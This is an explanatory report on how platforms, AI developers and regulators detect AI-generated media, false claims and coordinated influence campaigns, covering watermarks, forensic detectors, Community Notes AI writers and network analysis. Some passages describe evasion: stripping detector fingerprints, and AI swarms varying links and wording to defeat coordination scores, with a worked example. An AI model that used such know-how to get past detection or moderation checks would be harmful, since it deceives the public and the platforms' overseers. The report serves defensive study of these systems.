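A high z shows that a model using that key probably wrote much of the text. It doesn't show who posted the text or why, and a journalist who quoted a long chatbot answer would trigger the same result. A low z doesn't rule out that another model wrote the text. This method is least useful against the people trying hardest to deceive, because they can run a downloadable model on their own computer and leave the watermark out.

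### Forensic detectors for images, audio and video

Forensic detectors work without cooperation from the generator's makers. Developers train them on genuine and generated files to tell the two apart by faint differences in features such as image noise, voice frequencies, or the match between lips and speech. A trained detector gives each file a score. It may still miss a fake if it examines the wrong part of the file. For example, a detector that examines only the picture would pass a genuine video with a cloned voice.

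A detector's score, whether high or low, does not prove how content was made. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-made images and 5% of genuine ones. A flag is then 16 times as likely for an AI-made image as for a genuine one, and a clean result is nearly five times as likely for a genuine image. If compression and reposting changed those rates to 60% and 15%, a flag would be only four times as likely for an AI-made image, and a clean result only about twice as likely for a genuine one. At those rates, most flags would be wrong if only a small share of the images checked were AI-made.

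Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, reviews earlier research and concludes that detectors do well in controlled tests but get worse when they meet unfamiliar generators, and worse still when platforms recompress and resize the files. Detectors learn the traces left by the generators in their training data. A new generator may leave different traces, and compression can remove faint ones. Attackers can also remove or forge these traces, known as "fingerprints". In a study that Elmas cites, attackers who knew how the system worked succeeded in more than 80% of cases.

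The best-known test on material from real platforms is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), for which Chandra and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. The material came from 88 websites and was in 52 languages. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of openly available detectors, a measure of how well they rank fakes above genuine items, fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

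Generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so those scores are a poor guide to how well current detectors would catch current fakes. *Fit for Purpose? Deepfake Detection in the Real World* (2025), a later benchmark, tested detectors on political deepfakes shared on social media since 2018. Paid detectors again did better than free ones, but all struggled, particularly with video. Newer evidence on the companies' own detectors, such as Indicator's test from August 2026, is no more encouraging, although a journalist trying to fool a detector does not measure its average accuracy.

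The larger change since 2024 is that platforms have begun to act on such signals without waiting for the user. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced that from May 2026 the company would automatically label videos in which its systems detected significant photorealistic use of AI that the creator had not disclosed. The announcement gives no error rates.

YouTube's rules for correcting these labels depend on how strong the evidence is. A creator who thinks the detector made a mistake can change the label, but the label is permanent if YouTube's own tools made the content or if C2PA metadata indicates that it is fully AI-generated. This seems sensible for honest creators, but a dishonest creator can apparently remove a correct label the same way if the video has no such metadata.

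### Detectors for text

If a text has no watermark, a detector has to rely on style. One approach is to train a classifier on human and machine writing. Another is to measure statistical properties of the text, such as how predictable its words are. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd*, chose the second approach to estimate how much machine-written text was on Reddit. They expected trained classifiers to do worse on Reddit comments, because most had learned from news articles and essays, and no large labelled set of Reddit comments was available to retrain them.

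The detection tool Fast-DetectGPT uses a small language model to calculate how probable the words of a text are, then compares this with the probability of slightly altered versions. Machine-written text tends to contain words that are more probable, according to a language model, than the alternatives, so altering it should lower its probability more than altering human writing would.

La Cava and colleagues collected 38.1 million comments written in 51 Reddit communities between January 2022 and December 2024. They examined only comments of at least 250 tokens (very roughly 190 English words), which left 9.0 million, less than a quarter of the total. A platform could not exclude shorter comments so easily. They counted a comment as machine-written only if the estimated probability was at least 0.99.

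Short posts are hard to classify for the same reason that watermarks are hard to detect in them. Each word adds only a little evidence, so in a 20-word post a few unusual choices can outweigh the rest. A post such as "BREAKING: the president has resigned" would probably read the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

In most communities and months, the detector flagged only a small share of comments. The share reached 1.28% in a politics community in September 2023 and 8.46% in a community for teenagers in February 2023. Nobody knows who wrote the flagged comments, so the study couldn't measure how often the detector was right. La Cava and colleagues interpret the consistently high figures for teenagers as early adoption of AI. But their data begin almost a year before ChatGPT came out, and the rate would also be high throughout if something about teenagers' writing set off the detector.

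Indicator reported in June 2026 that Pangram, a newer commercial detector, often misclassified AI-written text when the chatbot had been told to rhyme. Few disinformation campaigns use rhyme, but the result shows that a detector that does well on ordinary prose can fail when the style changes.

A text detector gives an operator very little evidence to act on when it checks a single short post. It may be more useful for an account with hundreds of posts, since the evidence adds up if the same person or program wrote them all.

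### Do platforms label what they could recognise?

AI-made content should be easiest to identify when it comes from a major generator that marks its output. In late 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best on images, labelling 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings.

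In March 2026, Indicator published a second audit of the same five platforms, using more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half, and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Indicator found that whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it, and the platform. Indicator traced some failures to the generators. Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA records to images and videos from its own website.

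These rates probably overstate how many deceptive posts get a label, because Indicator used well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark their output. The rates also don't measure how often platforms wrongly label content that wasn't made by AI. Indicator posted only AI content, so a platform that labeled every post as AI would have scored 100%.

#### What Meta can label automatically

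In its March 2026 decision, the Oversight Board explained that Meta could automatically label only still images, using metadata that generators embed in them. For video and audio, the ordinary "AI Info" label depended on users disclosing that they had used AI. Meta also had two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for content particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Only its in-house policy teams could apply them, after a person had reviewed the post, and the Board found that these reviews were infrequent.

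Disclosure works for users who aren't trying to deceive anyone. The Board's case concerned a fake war video from a page posing as a news outlet, and the Board pointed out that such a user would not have exposed the deception by disclosing the use of AI. The problem was also largest in video. The decision cites a BBC report that three deceptive AI-generated videos of the 2025 Israel-Iran war drew more than 100 million views.

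Meta responded to the Board's recommendations in May. According to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, by the Board's co-chair, Mansour, the company said it was exploring better detection tools and more robust watermarks, and was still assessing whether it could use the "High Risk" labels more often. It declined to create a separate set of rules for AI-generated content.

On 2 December 2026, Meta announced new rules for Facebook and Instagram. Users must now disclose realistic AI images as well as video and audio. If Meta detects realistic AI content that a user has not disclosed, it stops recommending the post to people who don't follow the account. Profiles that repeatedly break the rule can lose recommendations altogether.

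Meta also appears to detect some signs of AI in video now. According to Engadget's *Meta will start penalizing accounts that don't label 'realistic' AI content*, Instagram alerts users before they post if it detects watermarks or other signs of AI. The alert refers to "your reel", Instagram's name for a short video, and says the signals come from the tools used to make the content. This suggests Meta can label a marked video automatically, which is more than the Board described in March. It is much weaker evidence that Meta can recognise an AI-generated video without such marks.

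ETV Bharat's *Instagram Makes AI Labels Compulsory For Realistic Photos Under New Meta Rules* (2026) reports that Meta acknowledges the signs that content was made by AI can go missing and that it can't catch every piece of AI content. Under the new rules, a label does not reduce a post's reach, so a deceptive video that its maker has correctly labelled can still appear in recommendations unless it breaks another rule. Some Oversight Board members had argued in March that Meta should also demote "High Risk AI" content or stop recommending it.

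### Genuine content declared fake

In May 2024 Meta introduced the label "Made with AI", then discovered that its system was applying it to pictures with only minor AI edits. The company later changed the wording to "AI info", which covers content that AI made or edited, according to the Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. The new wording was more accurate but less informative, because a retouched photograph and an invented scene could now carry the same label.

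Such mistakes have worse consequences for users under the December rules. In 2024, if Meta mistook a photographer's genuine picture for an AI image, the picture got an unwanted label. Now it may stop reaching new people until the photographer falsely labels it as AI-made or wins a review. Meta exempts pictures with minor edits, but Engadget notes that some AI editing tools will trigger Meta's warnings. Meta says it settles most reviews quickly, although even a short delay could matter for news footage.

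People outside the platforms can also wrongly dismiss genuine footage. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this problem the "liar's dividend". Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. The liar doesn't need to make a fake or prove anything, because some doubt may be enough.

During the protests in Iran and the US operation to capture Venezuela's president in 2026, the Oversight Board observed some people presenting AI-made content as authentic and others claiming that authentic content was fake. During the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged that the video was probably AI-generated, although the prison had really been attacked. A fake video of a real event is especially useful to people who want to deny the event,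 because viewers can mistake a correct debunking of the video for evidence that the event never happened.

Some evidence suggests that people are growing more suspicious of genuine content. Elmas studied a Reddit community that tries to work out whether pictures and videos are real. Where the answer was known, the community judged 55 of 166 genuine posts to be AI-made and missed 24 of 119 AI-made ones. The odds that it would misjudge a genuine post rose by about 16% a month over the year. People who visit such a forum expect to see fakes, so its error rate probably doesn't apply to the wider public. The trend is more worrying, though it could mean that members had started choosing more confusing photographs.

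Detectors can make it easier to falsely deny that a video is genuine. Suppose ten public detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one will flag a given genuine video is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Someone wanting to discredit the video could try all ten and publish only the result that helped. Real detectors tend to make some of the same mistakes, which would lower the figure, but a single flag from a detector chosen by an interested party is still poor evidence that a video is fake.

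Platforms can label genuine footage as well as fakes. Instagram has begun to label photos and videos taken with its own camera and some other supported cameras. But most genuine footage will lack this label for years, and ETV Bharat reports that a missing label means only that the system could not confirm the source. If viewers start to distrust unlabelled footage, they could be less likely than before to believe a witness who filmed with an old phone.

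### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the companies that supply generators and the people or organisations that use them. Suppliers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read, and make the output detectable as AI-made. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing are exempt.

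Users have to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Works that are clearly artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that doesn't spoil them. Users must also disclose AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties don't cover personal, non-professional use. It is unclear whether that exception would protect a teenager in Burkina Faso who hoped to make money from advertising, and a European regulator would struggle to enforce the rules against him anyway.

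These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment extended the deadline for the marking requirement to 2 December 2026 for suppliers whose generators were already on the market.

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies meet the requirements. Under its first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, suppliers would be asked to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, on the grounds that no single technique was sufficient. This is reasonable, since the watermark would remain if someone stripped the metadata. The combination would do little about generators whose makers ignore the law or models that users have modified themselves.

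Article 50 also does not require a platform to read the marks or show a label when someone else uploads the file. A company could comply with the marking duty and its images could still appear without a label, as many did in Indicator's audits. California's AI Transparency Act closes part of this gap from 1 January 2027, when large platforms must detect standard provenance data, make it available to users, and not knowingly strip it from files.

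## How do systems judge that content is false or part of a campaign?

A correct AI label on the French coup video would not have shown whether a coup had happened. Platforms therefore also check whether claims are true and look for accounts that secretly work together. They need both methods because some false posts come from one person acting alone and some campaigns spread mostly true news.

### Claims that someone has already checked

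Many rumours recur, so the approach that takes the least work is to check whether a post repeats a claim that fact-checkers have already reviewed. This is called claim matching. Software turns the text of a post, including any speech in a video, into an embedding and searches a database of fact-checks for the most similar ones. A second model then checks whether the post makes the same claim. If it does, the platform can attach the fact-check or reuse its verdict.

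Claim matching can catch a rumour that someone has reworded or translated, which hashing can't. But two sentences can be very similar when only one is true. For example, "Officials closed three polling stations in Lyon" differs by one word from the same claim about Lille. A post that debunks a rumour also closely resembles the rumour. Verdicts can go out of date too. The claim that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn from the Irish presidential race was false in October 2025, but a claim like this becomes true as soon as the candidate does withdraw.

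The method also needs a steady supply of new fact-checks, and Meta has stopped paying for them in the United States. It is replacing them there with a version of Community Notes, the system on X in which volunteers write short corrections with sources. The volunteers may still need professional fact-checkers. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that notes about already documented falsehoods are twice as likely as other notes to cite fact-checkers.

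### Claims that nobody has checked

If no fact-check matches, the system has to look for evidence itself. It turns the claim into search queries, collects the pages it finds, and gives them to a language model, which decides whether they support the claim, contradict it, or leave it unresolved. Without the search, the model would have to rely on its training data, which can't cover events that happened after it was collected.

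The Community Writer, which drafts notes for X, is one of the best-documented systems of this kind. According to Miller and colleagues, who built it at SpaceXAI, its models search the web and X, open images and videos, and produce no note if the post doesn't need one or the sources are too weak. Two models each write up to three drafts, and the software keeps the best one from each. Other models then check the two remaining drafts and can reject them. One of these models compares screenshots of the post and the cited sources. If a note claims that a video shows an older event, the source must contain exactly the same footage.

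The system discards most of what it drafts. These are the figures for the largest stream of posts it processed in June 2026:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Entered the stream | 682,889 |
| Selected for an attempt | 116,649 |
| Received a draft note | 76,787 |
| Had a note submitted to human raters | 8,981 |
| Had a note shown to all users | 946 |

The software dropped the draft notes for 88% of the posts that had received one. Some of those drafts may have been correct, because the filters mainly predict whether raters will find a note helpful, and a correct note can fail if it is badly written or corrects something trivial. Still, the figures suggest that an operator should not act on a language model's first verdict.

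Bad sources can also mislead the model. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. They think the network is mainly aimed at the software that collects training data for language models. The same pages could also turn up in a search, and a system that counted each copy as a separate source would wrongly treat the repetition as confirmation.

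#### Why is breaking news hardest?

In the first minutes after a false report appears, a search may find no reliable sources, only other posts repeating the claim. The system then has to decide how much the lack of news coverage counts against the claim.

As an illustration, take a claim that is as likely to be true as false before anyone searches. Let d be the chance that a reliable outlet would have reported the event by now if it were real, and assume that no reliable outlet reports events that did not happen. If the search finds no report, the probability that the claim is true is

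(1 − d) / (2 − d).

A real coup in Paris might have a 40% chance of appearing in reliable news within ten minutes and a 99% chance within two hours. If the initial probability that the coup is real is 50%, finding no reports after ten minutes would lower it to only 38%, but finding none after two hours would lower it to 1%. For an attack on a remote village where the phone network is down, the chance of coverage might still be only 10% after two hours. Finding no reports by then would lower the probability that the attack is real from 50% to only 47%.

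A system that treated "no evidence found" as "false" would suppress many of the earliest witness reports of real events, particularly in places with few reporters. If it waited for evidence, a fake could spread for hours. Labeling a report as unconfirmed would do less harm than suppressing it if the report turned out to be true, but the platform would need to remove the label promptly once the report was confirmed.

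The Community Writer deals with this partly by reconsidering any post it first processed within 45 minutes of publication. It does so after a further 45 minutes, when users may have suggested sources. In June 2026 these second attempts led to displayed notes on only 58 posts. Miller and colleagues observe that human-written notes often do well on fast-moving topics, where someone who follows the subject may know things that a search can't yet find.

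### A vote that rewards agreement between opponents

On Community Notes, volunteers' ratings determine whether users see a note, whether a human or a machine wrote it. Volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and an algorithm looks for notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Under a simple majority vote, the larger political side could control which notes users see.

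The algorithm estimates a viewpoint for each rater from their past ratings, without asking about their politics. In simplified form, it then finds the values that best fit this equation:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

The last term accounts for support that comes from political agreement, and only the remaining support counts as helpfulness. In the example below, the baseline is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning raters.

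| | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Overall average if 90% of raters lean left | Slant | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.88 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Note A has the higher overall average, but all its support comes from one side, so its helpfulness score is zero. Note B has a higher helpfulness score, and X displays it if that score passes a set threshold. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. In practice, a note needs about ten ratings before it can appear.

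The notes that do appear seem useful. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. But display depends on agreement rather than truth, so a well-supported correction stays hidden if one side refuses to accept it. This is probably most common on the most divisive subjects. Only about one in ten human-written notes with enough ratings to be judged is displayed.

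### What happened when AI began writing the notes?

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting language models write notes while leaving the ratings entirely to people. X opened Community Notes to AI writers on this basis in September 2025.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using more than 108,000 ratings. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones, but the comparison was unfair because the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings against 51 for the human notes. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, and where a post had both kinds of note, the human one usually came first.

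In the individual ratings, however, politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher than the human ones. The advantage was smaller among people with stronger views, particularly on the right. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes still scored higher, at 0.21 against 0.18, but the difference in how many would have been displayed could have been due to chance.

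The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It did best on subjects such as health, where it could cite established authorities. Often no such authority has addressed a newly generated video, so AI notes probably work less well on AI-generated disinformation than their overall results suggest.

By June 2026 X had given AI writers with good records earlier access to many more posts. Miller and colleagues report that the Community Writer then produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer's note came first 60% of the time. The median post was still about three hours old when it entered the largest stream, and much of its audience may already have seen it by then.

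Both studies come from people with an interest in the result. Miller and colleagues evaluated their own product. Li and Bakker tested a note writer they had built, and they had earlier written the 2025 proposal with X staff. Both studies measured how people rated the notes, which is weaker evidence than an independent check of their accuracy.

#### Do people still decide?

People still decide which proposed notes everyone sees, but they increasingly choose from options that software has selected. The Community Writer selects posts, writes and filters notes, and can delete a note after only three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. It also learns to skip posts that too few people will see, because notes on them would never get ten ratings. Like Meta's review queue, it therefore probably neglects false rumours with small audiences.

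Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that human contributors saw no need to write an alternative. It could also mean that human contributors hadn't noticed the posts, or that they write less when an AI has usually written a note first. If they are writing less for that reason, the system could gradually lose the people who do best on breaking news.

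### Signs of coordination

To find a campaign, systems compare accounts. Independent people rarely post the same unusual text and share the same obscure links within minutes of each other. Platforms can also see which accounts log in from the same device or internet address, while outsiders have to rely mostly on public posts.

An account's position in the network can also help identify a campaign. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian operation in which fake "amplifier" accounts spread posts by fake "creators", such as invented political scientists. An amplifier might look ordinary until an analyst notices that it promotes the same few creators as dozens of other accounts.

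Software can score how similar two accounts are by comparing the links they have shared. Suppose each account has shared eight links, and six of those links appear on both lists. Together the accounts have shared ten different links. The simplest score is the number of links in common divided by this total, or 6/10 = 0.6.

But two strangers who follow the news will share many of the same popular stories. To correct for this, the analyst can add up weights instead of counting links, giving each link a weight of log₁₀(10,000/n), where n is the number of accounts that shared it. A story that 1,000 accounts shared gets a weight of 1, and an obscure page that only ten shared gets 3.

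| Pair of accounts | Six links in common | Four other links | Simple score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people who follow the news | Popular | Obscure | 0.6 | 6/18 = 0.33 |
| Two accounts promoting one website | Obscure | Popular | 0.6 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the software would connect only the second pair. Repeating this for every pair produces a map of connections, and a dense cluster is a reason to investigate.

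A high score is still weak evidence of who controls the accounts. OpenAI found that an X account in one China-linked operation had posted the same images as accounts in an earlier operation, but concluded that this overlap was not enough to prove a connection between the two. Operators can copy each other, and a sincere supporter may share the same material.

### Would a swarm of AI personas look independent?

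All these scores depend on operators repeating themselves, usually because writing hundreds of different personas by hand takes too much work. Schroeder and colleagues argue that language models remove this limit. They describe a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision. Such accounts could use local slang and post at irregular hours, so they would no longer look alike.

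In the earlier example, suppose the operator copied the promoted pages to different web addresses, so that the second pair of accounts had only one obscure link in common. Their weighted score would fall from 0.82 to 3/37, or 0.08, although the same person still controlled both accounts. An analyst could compare the meaning of the pages instead of their addresses, but the operator could then vary the arguments too.

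Schroeder and colleagues expect defenders to keep finding imperfect traces of coordination, and attackers to respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. They think detection should aim to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, since it can't prevent them all. They recommend constant monitoring with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that would label posts likely to come from a swarm. They acknowledge that swarms could manipulate the feedback behind these shields to get legitimate opponents blocked.

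The paper predicts where the technology is heading but reports no experiment. The best available counterevidence is Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026). Every influence network it describes used generative AI in some form, and Meta still found them through behaviour, technical traces and network analysis. One commercial operation based in Israel used AI to write large numbers of relevant comments that boosted its main accounts. Meta removed 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to it. Varying the wording of the comments would not have hidden that they kept promoting the same few accounts, although Meta does not explain which signals exposed the operation.

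Meta concludes that behavioural detection remains effective. Its report is reasonable evidence that using AI doesn't make a campaign undetectable, but it can't show how many campaigns Meta misses, because it covers only those Meta caught. Meta also writes that it has not yet seen attackers use autonomous agents extensively, so its defences may not have faced the kind of swarm that worries Schroeder and colleagues. Meta expects defenders' advantage to be temporary.

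A platform could test its detectors better by letting researchers run a swarm of known size in a closed copy of its network, and then publishing how many of the accounts the detectors found. The researchers could add a real volunteer campaign to measure false positives.

Some accounts leave almost no behaviour to compare, so a platform has to rely on how they were created. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that had been mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age before they were sold or used. Small networks are difficult because they contain few pairs of accounts to compare. An operation run from France and Spain had only eight Facebook accounts, which can form only 28 pairs and would be easy to overlook on a platform with billions of users. Its 24 Facebook pages still had about 184,200 followers and reached audiences in France and seven African countries.

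### What can AI developers see?

An AI developer can see what users ask its models to do, so it may be able to spot a campaign before any posts reach a platform. WDBO reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said it might see an operation "while the operation is still being built". Investigators can link accounts that make similar requests, ban them, and share their findings with the platforms.

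Users' requests to a chatbot can reveal much more than the finished posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes users who wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked for comments in English, and told it to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. A platform would have seen only the comments. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), another group asked for code to automate logins across several platforms and had ChatGPT edit its internal work reports.

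But a developer sees only the part of a campaign that uses its own model. The Russian users were promoting a supposed research body called the International Burke Institute, and OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles on the institute's website. Many were copies of real academic work, sometimes under the wrong author's name. Banning the ChatGPT accounts did not remove the website. The operators could also switch to another company's model, or run one on their own computers, where no developer would see their requests.

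#### What can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check some of the claims about the institute. OpenAI published links to several copied articles and reported that 34 of the 36 articles it sampled came from elsewhere. In *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that researchers listed by the institute denied being affiliated with it, which supports the claim that the institute was deceptive.

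The claim that Russians were behind the ChatGPT accounts is much harder to check, because the evidence is in private conversations and login records. OpenAI wrote that the accounts "very likely" originated in Russia and that it could not determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported two more operations. One had set up a fake think-tank in Latin America whose local staff apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. OpenAI rated its impact at the second-highest level on a scale, citing evidence that it had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. OpenAI had never rated an operation that high before. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned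 or who ultimately ran them.

Some of the information about that operation came from the operators' own reports, which are poor evidence of impact. OpenAI could not confirm everything in them, and found that the operators had asked its models for incidents they could falsely take credit for. People who run campaigns for a client or a boss have a reason to exaggerate. A developer that finds campaigns also has some reason to present them as important, because this makes its safety work look more valuable.

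The other operation, from Iran, placed almost 100 articles in real news outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* reports evidence against one supposed American freelancer, including Instagram location data that placed his account in Iran. OpenAI provided the data in screenshots, and the account appeared to be suspended by then, so readers could no longer easily check the data.

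These reports also can't show how common such campaigns are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and describes its cases as the most notable and novel rather than typical. WDBO counted nine influence operations among them. A higher count in a later report could reflect more campaigns, better detection, or the inclusion of more cases.

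### Judging behaviour instead of truth

Meta says it acts against coordinated networks because of their deceptive behaviour, whatever they post. This means it can stop campaigns that use true material. A Russian network that targeted Armenia's June 2026 election used accounts with false identities to repeatedly promote genuine news articles that suited its aims. Even a perfect fact-checking system would not have flagged those articles.

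Schroeder and colleagues also prefer this approach because it doesn't make a platform or government the judge of truth, although they add that professional fact-checkers have proved accurate and consistent. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Industrialized Deception*, reach a similar conclusion because they expect AI agents to adjust their content until classifiers no longer catch it, which would make behaviour the better target.

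Judging behaviour has its own risks, because legitimate movements coordinate too. A trade union may ask thousands of members to post the same text at noon. Supporters can also appear coordinated by chance. Suppose 10,000 supporters of a campaign each share its six announcements, at random moments within an hour of each one. The chance that two particular supporters post within five minutes of each other is about 16% for one announcement and only 0.0017% for all six. But 10,000 people form almost 50 million pairs, so about 830 pairs would do so for all six by chance. An analyst who assumed that people post at random times throughout the day would expect no such pairs and might treat all 830 as suspicious.

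The supporters really are coordinating, so a better similarity score would not solve this problem. They differ from a covert campaign because they are who they claim to be. A platform needs separate evidence of deception, such as an account that claims to be in Ohio but always logs in from another country. Even this evidence can mislead, since an exile may hide their location for safety and staff at a small charity may share one computer.

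Some governments combine the two kinds of judgement. France set up a unit, VIGINUM, in July 2021 to detect foreign digital interference. Its founding decree covers operations that involve a foreign state or other foreign entity, deliberately spread manifestly inaccurate or misleading claims on a massive scale by artificial or automated means, and could harm France's fundamental interests. VIGINUM has published the code of one of its tools, D3lta, which finds texts that copy, reword or translate one another. The unit works with publicly accessible data, so it lacks the device and login records that platforms can use.

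Requiring all these conditions should protect a French protest movement that coordinates openly, because it isn't foreign and may not be spreading falsehoods. But it will also miss harmful content that meets only some of them. The coup video was false and came from abroad, but it apparently had no hidden network behind it, so to catch it, software would have had to recognise that the story was false.

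## How do decisions drift from what the designers intended?

Every check described so far depends on choices made at a particular time, such as which examples to train on, how to word a rule, and where to set a threshold. Drift is a growing gap between a system's decisions and what its designers intended. It can appear even if the software works exactly as it did at launch, because the posts, the rules, and the tactics for evading the filters keep changing.

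The designers' intention can itself be hard to establish. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 26,300 words in Meta's moderation policies and 3,000 in those of Bluesky, a smaller social network. They gave Bluesky's rules to two AI models. For posts on which the models disagreed, two of the researchers independently judged which model had made the better decision. Their agreement scored 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. For posts like these, there may be no single intended decision for a system to drift from. Drift is easier to recognise when the rules give a plain answer, for example by exempting satire, and the system does something else.

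### Learning from reviewers instead of the rules

Some of the gap between a system's decisions and its designers' intentions can exist from the day it launches. A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions learns to reproduce them, even when they depart from the policy. Reviewers work fast, often lack context, and may not know the dialect. People's judgements also depend partly on which groups they belong to, according to research cited in *xList-Hate*, a February 2026 paper on detecting hate speech.

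Training can magnify reviewers' errors or remove them. Suppose a policy allows satire, but hurried reviewers take down 60% of satirical news clips in one language. A model trained on their decisions that always picks the most likely one would take down nearly all of the clips. If the reviewers had taken down only 10%, the same kind of model would leave nearly all of them up and make fewer errors than they did. A model can therefore make fewer mistakes than reviewers overall and still treat one group of users much worse.

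Majumdar and colleagues found signs of both wrongful flags and misses in Bluesky's past decisions. They read 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as violations, spread evenly over nine categories, and agreed that 83.7% were violations. They also read 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and judged 34.6% of those to be violations. A model trained to copy Bluesky's decisions could learn both kinds of mistake. But the researchers are not professional moderators, and Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators follow, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct under those rules.

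Meta trains its moderation language models on human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which relays a June 2026 Financial Times report. Meta's tests of the models against its most experienced reviewers should show when a model departs from their judgement, but they can't reveal mistakes that the model and the reviewers share.

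### Posts and adversaries change

A model can become outdated even if nobody is trying to evade it. For example, a classifier trained in 2025 might have learned that a synthetic newsreader is a sign of a fake bulletin. If real broadcasters later start using synthetic newsreaders, the classifier will flag honest news. Adversaries make models outdated faster, because they can see which of their posts survive and make more like them.

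Drift shows up differently in an operator's figures depending on what has changed. At launch, the system from the earlier example catches 90% of the 10,000 fakes among 10 million daily posts and wrongly flags 0.01% of innocent posts. The table compares two illustrative changes.

| | Targets | Correct flags | False flags | Precision | Missed targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10,000 | 9,000 | 999 | 90% | 1,000 |
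| Targets fall to 0.02% of posts | 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,000 | 64% | 200 |
| Adversaries cut recall to 50% | 10,000 | 5,000 | 999 | 83% | 5,000 |

Targets might fall to 0.02% of posts after an election, when the campaigns around it stop. The model would still catch the same share of fakes and wrongly flag the same share of innocent posts, but more than a third of its flags would now be wrong. If the operator had justified automatic removal by saying that nine flags in ten were right, that justification would no longer hold, even though nobody had changed the system.

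When adversaries cut recall to 50%, the system misses five times as many fakes, but its precision falls by only seven points. Precision falls further in the quiet period after the election, so an operator who watched precision alone would worry more about that period than about a filter that had started to fail. The number of flags is no better as a warning. It drops from about 10,000 a day to 2,800 in the quiet period and to 6,000 when adversaries cut recall, and an operator could easily take either drop as good news.

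To tell the two situations apart, the operator has to check a random sample of unflagged posts. A sample of 10,000 would contain about one missed fake at launch and about five after the adversaries had adapted, so the sample has to be large. The people checking it must also be able to recognise the fakes.

### Rules change before models do

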